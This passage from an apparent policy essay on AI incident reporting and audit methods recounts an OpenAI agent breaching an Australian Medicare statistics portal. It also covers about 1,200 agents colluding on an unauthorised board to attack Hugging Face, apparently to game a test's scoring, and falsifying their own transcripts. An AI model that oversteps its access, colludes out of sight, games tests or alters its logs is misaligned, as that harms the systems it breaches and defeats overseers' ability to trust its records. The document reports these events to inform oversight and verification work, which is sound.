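The OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

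OpenAI found the breach after the Hugging Face attack, during a review of past training and testing. It had documented the breach internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell Australia. If the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cyberattacks had applied from 12 August, the first report would have been due by 17 August.

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff noticed it the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, so the government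 was responsible for part of the delay. A reporting rule therefore needs to name a recipient as well as a deadline. New York's registration portal, for example, gives developers one place to send reports.

In the email, OpenAI summarised which files its agent had read and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. It offered a briefing and "supporting evidence" on request. Services Australia could test the vulnerability on its own server, but unless that server had kept good logs, the agency needed OpenAI's records to check what the agent had done.

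Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 24 September 2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but now thought it better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

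A company can send a short first notice and correct it later, as the EU Code already provides. This responds to the reasonable argument for waiting, which is that a hasty notice can be wrong and cause needless alarm.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Few regulators could run such a search even if they held a complete copy of the logs. A regulator could more realistically ask OpenAI to file its search method and a list of its findings, then have someone repeat the search on a sample.

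At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That finding is reassuring if Anthropic searched as widely as OpenAI, but much less so if it checked only a few tests.

### Australia's plans for mandatory reporting

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It covers both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developers did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create a reporting duty or set a start date.

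The government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Kwon had told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

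According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This would matter a great deal for incidents that only the developer can find, because if every breach that OpenAI uncovered in its old logs led to a fine, the company would have less reason to keep looking. But too much protection could let a careless company escape punishment by reporting promptly. The review also proposed considering a new offence of failing to prevent a model from causing harm. Lawmakers would have to decide how that offence applied to a company that had reported itself.

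The government has published the recommendations but not the full review. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot see the evidence for the recommendations, although the emails tabled in November provide some of the missing information.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outsiders examine far more of its records of the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three reviewers came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the third came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

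The outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed.

The reviewers relied mainly on transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also received messages that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

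| Visit | Records available | Who selected the transcripts, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries | OpenAI, by searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same records, about 285 transcripts in all | As before |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set | OpenAI, by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board |

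The original plan was a single two-day visit. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day, and the reviewers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader records. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing records because assembling the rest would take much longer.

During the second visit, the reviewers tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the reviewers back to study a fuller set.

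After the third visit, the reviewers did much better on the same kind of check, tracing 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a likely agent or script. They could not trace the last one. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they concluded that their transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

This was a good check of completeness because the reviewers compared one set of records with another. An auditor might find Calder's nine unreported tests in the same way, by comparing its test reports with its computing bills. The method is limited, however, because the reviewers could not use the board to find an agent that had never posted on it, and because OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

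The reviewers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some entries in their own transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, the published account would have missed this and been based on a minority of the relevant transcripts.

### Findings and limits

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks in a hacking test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few considered alerting a human, but the reviewers found none that tried.

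Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the weaknesses of their evidence. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor normally has to consider whether a company has altered its records, but in this case the agents under investigation had altered some of them. A hash commitment made after an entry was falsified would only have preserved the false entry.

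OpenAI replaced a compromised internal system on 6 July. According to the company, this erased the messages that agents had left there. The reviewers saw one transcript from before that date. For the rest of the period before 6 July, they relied on OpenAI's statement that they had missed no critical step.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The reviewers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them.

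OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. The reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version the reviewers gave the company had more than 100. The public report begins with their statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

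METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The reviewers acknowledge that they considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reviewer who needs the company's invitation still has a reason to be cautious that a government inspector does not have.

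A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents in the United States. This criticism applies more to the limits on scope and publication than to the supply of records, since OpenAI twice gave the reviewers more than it had first offered.

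### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the reviewers' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers, METR and Redwood, issued a single joint report.

Wijk and colleagues explain what the agents did and how they reasoned. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI's own report discusses these subjects, but the reviewers did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

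Some of the most important facts about prevention therefore come only from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged missing several warning signs before the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, which was before the period that the reviewers could examine. These admissions are fairly credible because they make OpenAI look worse.

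The more favourable claims in OpenAI's technical report need more support. According to one heading, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The reviewers thought one set of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the scope of their review.

METR has called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation established much of what happened but did not determine whether it could happen again.

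### Standing access for outside reviewers

Companies have also promised to give outsiders access even when there has been no accident. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed framework for safety decisions. The policy relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. In some circumstances, outside experts review a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

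These experts can tell whether the public version leaves out anything important. But an unredacted report is still Anthropic's own account of its evidence, and a reviewer also needs the logs to check a test result. Anthropic can also change the policy. In February it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported.

The policy alone cannot give a regulator a right to the review, but Anthropic may have to attach the review to a Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice.

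On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator present during Calder's testing of a model could learn of the nine unreported tests before release.

METR's experience suggests that embedded evaluators will learn more if they can search the logs themselves instead of waiting for the company to select transcripts. It also suggests that their findings will be more useful to outsiders if the company can remove secrets but not criticism. A voluntary pledge does not entitle any regulator to a copy of those findings, so evaluators could send one only if their contracts allowed it.

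On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Checking internal controls is a form of process audit, so the auditor would not necessarily see the results of any particular safety test.

The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and in October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The overseer can ask to see an auditor's report, but the accord gives him no legal power to make a company share or publish it. Illinois's audit law will require developers to do both from 2028, though with redactions.

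### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has stronger powers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC can legally compel companies to hand over documents, and it does not need their agreement about which questions to ask. Wijk and colleagues describe the records they used to study the Hugging Face attack and the subjects they could not examine, so the FTC can work out which records to request. It could ask for the same transcripts, and for OpenAI's records from May and June that show why nobody acted on the warning signs.

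## How to check records that the regulator does not hold

An agency that gets access to a developer's records, as the FTC can, still has to decide whether to believe them. Calder might have changed a log after the test, written a document months later and backdated it, run a test several times and kept only the most reassuring run, or left a test off the list it shows to officials. The agency needs a different check for each of these problems.

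| Problem | Example | Checks that address it | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record | Calder rescores some successes as failures | A hash filed on the day of the test | Errors made before Calder filed the hash |
| Record written afterwards | Calder writes its reasons for accepting a risk after an accident | A hash filed on the day of the decision | Documents that no rule required Calder to hash |
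| Result selected from many runs | Calder runs a test five times and reports the lowest score | An inventory filed before testing, a repeat of the test, computing logs | Small informal trials |
| Record left out of the inventory | Calder lists 31 of its 40 tests | Computing logs, interviews, whistleblowers | Tests that used little computing power and few staff |

A developer can mislead an inspector by choosing which run to report, even if every log is genuine. Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of success at each of 200 attempts. Its score will vary by chance from run to run, and the lowest of five runs will typically be about 1.6 percent. Calder could report only that score and support it with a complete, unaltered log.

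### Filing an inventory and hashes

A regulator can make it hard to rewrite a log without storing the log itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before a test starts, Calder files an inventory entry with a serial number, the name of the model and the planned number of attempts.
2. When the test ends, Calder runs the log through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.
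3. Calder files the string the same day, and the regulator records the date.
4. When an inspector later asks for the log, she runs the same function on it and compares the two strings.

If anyone has changed a single score, the strings will differ, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Nobody can turn the string back into the log, but an official could work out the contents of a very short record, such as a yes-or-no decision, by hashing each possible answer and comparing the results. Calder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

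The inventory matters as much as the hash. Without it, Calder could file five hashes for five runs and later produce only the most favorable log. If the inventory lists a serial number that has no result, the regulator can see that Calder planned a test and did not report it. Calder then has to explain why, and it may have a good reason, such as a failed server.

A filed hash proves that a record existed by the filing date. If on release day Calder filed a hash of its reasons for accepting a risk, it can't have written those reasons after a later accident.

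A hash cannot show that the record was true when someone made it. If Calder's scoring program counts a half-finished attack as a failure, the log will be wrong and its hash will still match. A deleted log also cannot be recovered from its hash, so the regulator needs a rule on how long developers keep the logs.

### Checking one log with a hash tree

Calder has 2,000 transcripts from testing whether its model can attack a power grid. If Calder filed one hash of the whole set, an inspector would need all 2,000 transcripts to check any of them. A hash tree lets her check one transcript without seeing the rest.

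With eight transcripts, Calder would hash each one, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, giving four hashes. It would repeat both steps to get two hashes, and then a single hash, called the root, which it would file.

To check transcript 3, the inspector needs the transcript and three hashes: the hash of transcript 4, the joint hash of 1 and 2, and the joint hash of 5 to 8. She hashes transcript 3, joins the result with the hash of transcript 4 and hashes again. She then does the same with each of the other two hashes in turn. If the final result matches the filed root, she is reading the transcript that Calder committed to. She does not see the text of the other seven transcripts during the check.

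She would need 11 hashes for 2,000 transcripts, because 11 rounds of pairing can cover up to 2,048 files. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 352 bytes. Calder should file the number of transcripts along with the root, so that everyone agrees on how many there are.

### Sample sizes for spot checks

European vehicle assessors must spot-check a manufacturer's analyses, and an inspector could do the same with Calder's transcripts. Suppose Calder's scoring program wrongly marked 20 successes as failures, so that the true success rate is 4 percent instead of 3. The inspector reads 100 transcripts chosen at random. If there are N records, D of them are defective and she reads n, her chance of finding at least one defective record is:

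P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The fraction is the chance that every transcript in the sample is sound. It is close to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, because each of the 20 bad transcripts has a 95 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The inspector therefore has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bad transcript.

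| Defective records among 2,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 finds one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 percent | About 280 |
| 5 | 23 percent | About 900 |
| 1 | 5 percent | 1,900 |

Random sampling is therefore good at finding widespread carelessness but poor at finding a single hidden transcript. It also works well for very large sets of records, because the sample can stay small. If Calder had 200,000 transcripts and 1 percent were defective, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one defective transcript.

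These figures assume that the inspector recognises a defect when she reads it. If she notices only four in five, her chance of success with 100 transcripts and 20 defects falls from 64 to 56 percent.

They also assume that every set of 100 transcripts is equally likely to be drawn. If Calder picks the sample and avoids the 20 bad ones, the inspector will find nothing, even if Calder hands over 1,980 transcripts. The inspector will also find nothing if Calder leaves the 20 off its list and the inspector draws at random from the rest. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer draws the samples for its own Model Report, so the formula gives the AI Office no assurance about those samples.

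In a fairer procedure, Calder would first file the root and the number of transcripts. The inspector would then draw transcript numbers by a method that Calder could not predict, and Calder would produce those transcripts with the hashes needed to check them. If Calder knew the numbers before filing the root, it could put sound transcripts in those positions. The inspector should count any transcript that Calder cannot produce as defective.

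### Repeating a test on the same model

Reading logs can expose bad scoring, but it may not reveal that the testers made little effort to draw out what the model could do. Checking that requires rerunning the test with better tools or instructions.

The inspector must first confirm that she has the right model. Calder can file a hash of the weights on release day. The inspector then computes the hash on the test machine at Calder's offices, checks that it matches the filed one, and runs the 200 tasks. She does not need to take a copy of the weights.

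The inspector should not expect identical transcripts from a rerun. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving which model produced a reply, explains that ordinary AI calculations give slightly different results depending on the software and on how many requests the computer processes together. One changed word can then alter everything after it. She can compare success rates instead. Calder's rate was 3 percent. A second set of 2,000 attempts under the same conditions should give roughly 2 to 4 percent about 19 times in 20, so a rate of 8 percent would need an explanation.

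Two models with the same weights can behave differently if their instructions, tools or filters differ, so Calder should hash these settings too. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot watch the auditor's tests. If Calder could watch them, it could train its next model to pass.

The model that customers use may also differ from the one the inspector tested. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations that can reveal unauthorised changes to the model. Checking these fingerprints requires the model itself, so the method suits an inspector at Calder's offices better than a customer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and describes this as apparently feasible with current methods.

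### Computing logs, interviews and whistleblowers

An inspector cannot repeat a test she does not know about. To find such a test, she needs evidence that Calder created for some other purpose. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, the systematic tracking of a company's computing power to check that it was used as the company claimed.

Suppose Calder's scheduling system recorded 10,000 processor-hours under safety testing in the month before release, and the 31 listed tests account for 7,800. The other 2,200 hours might be the nine missing tests, crashed runs, or another team's work recorded under the wrong account. The inspector can then ask Calder what those hours were used for. METR's reviewers made a similar comparison at OpenAI when they traced the agents' messages back to transcripts.

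This method can miss small tests. If Calder's accounts are accurate only to within 2 percent, a test that took 150 hours will not stand out. Calder also writes its own scheduling logs, so an invoice from an outside cloud provider would be better evidence. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect that auditors doing lighter reviews will have to take the company's word for it.

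Interviews need less technology. An inspector can ask several engineers separately which tests they ran and compare their answers with the inventory. She should talk to people in different jobs, because an honest employee may know very little. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's crash report, for example, did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

An employee may also come forward without being asked. Brundage and colleagues favour protected channels for whistleblowers and, in the most demanding audits, rewards for people who disclose computing power that the company has not accounted for. Rewards may also attract false reports, but the inspector can check a report against the computing logs before acting on it.

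### Attested tests on secure hardware

Calder may not want to show the inspector its model weights, and the inspector may not want to show Calder her test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that keeps both secret. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator cannot read.

The developer sends its encrypted weights to a sealed computing environment, and the auditor sends her encrypted questions and scoring code. The environment runs the test and releases the score with a signed statement, called an attestation, which contains hashes of the weights, code and questions. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key. If the developer later claimed that the score belonged to a different model, the hash of that model's weights would not match the one in the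 attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second at a price of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and 12 cents on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). If each of the 2,000 attempts in Calder's grid test used 10,000 tokens, a model of this size running at the slower speed would need about four months on one machine and cost about $1,160.

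The secure hardware had no GPU, which caused much of the delay. The researchers estimate that a version with secure GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use. Memory limits also forced them to compress the model, which scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on the GPU. In a test of dangerous abilities, a similar drop could make the model look safer than the one on sale.

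Everyone involved must trust the hardware vendor, which in this case was Amazon. The parties could run the test on several vendors' hardware and compare the results, but a flaw in any of the machines could then leak the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement on secure GPUs, so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

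### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a stated result. The person checking it learns nothing else about the secret inputs, and it does not depend on trusted hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to certify that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated test score.

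The main obstacle was the amount of computation these proofs required. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described them as infeasible for large models. That was no longer quite true by November, when Anthropic and its collaborators had released FlashProve, a research prototype run on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg, at MoonMath.ai, published a different system, Sable, whose proofs do not completely hide the model's weights.

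| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | About 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
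| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of words | No | Yes |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use. The developer must also prepare a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would prove the same number in about nine seconds.

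Speed varies widely between proof systems and machines. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), researchers using ordinary processors and a different proof system needed almost nine minutes for a 16-token text on GPT-2 Large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters.

A safety-test transcript of an attack on a simulated power grid would probably exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only one token of the model's reply, although an optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and this version sometimes chooses different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary use matched that version's top choice at every word. Calder therefore couldn't use FlashProve to certify exact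 copies of its old logs, and would have to run the tests on the whole-number version from the start.

Sable can handle longer transcripts. At 16,384 tokens each, the 2,000 attempts in the grid test would take one GPU about nine days and cost roughly $550 at the GPU price Solberg uses. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them entirely. Calder would use up a tenth of that number on one test, so the system is better suited to models whose weights are already public. Its whole-number arithmetic also reduces accuracy slightly. On two general tests, the Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their ordinary versions.

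*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that spot-checks the calculation itself. The developer commits to every step of the calculation in a hash tree, then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove a run. But a single check may miss cheating, and the opened paths reveal some of the weights.

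None of these proofs alone solves the problem of selection. Calder could run the grid test five times and prove only the lowest score, unless the regulator had fixed the number of runs in advance. If the model's output is partly random, the regulator must also control the random numbers, as Sable allows. A proof that the model produced a reply does not show that the simulated power grid worked properly or that the scoring was correct.

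### Auditor access and levels of assurance

An outside auditor can use these methods only if the developer gives her enough access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that auditors need at least black-box access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs. This gives them direct evidence of how the model behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more, including white-box access to the model's internal workings.

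An inspector with black-box access could repeat the grid test. But neither black-box nor white-box access to the model would reveal Calder's nine unreported tests, because the evidence of them is in the company's records.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which cover access to the company as well as to the model. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Can detect | May miss |
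|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's outputs and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps between policy and documentation | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
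| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, hardware samples | Small hidden runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, so they might well discover that Calder had reported the lowest of five runs. But they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. If Calder had hidden nine tests, auditors would probably need level 3 to find them.

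In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They suggested early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, provided in both cases that large investments began soon. Some of the necessary tools are still at an early stage. For instance, level 3 might use a "proof of training", which would help auditors check how a developer produced its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters and gives a proving time of about 131 seconds for the largest on a 512-token challenge. Some of its performance figures, however, are estimates based on smaller measurements.

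Independence requirements also become stricter. At level 3, the audited company may no longer pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit. Illinois, by contrast, will let developers choose and pay their auditors.

A developer can still refuse to hand over a record at any level. If it refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a conclusion against the company, as auditors in other fields already do, with a fair process for settling disputes. Otherwise Calder could do better by withholding a damaging log than by handing it over.
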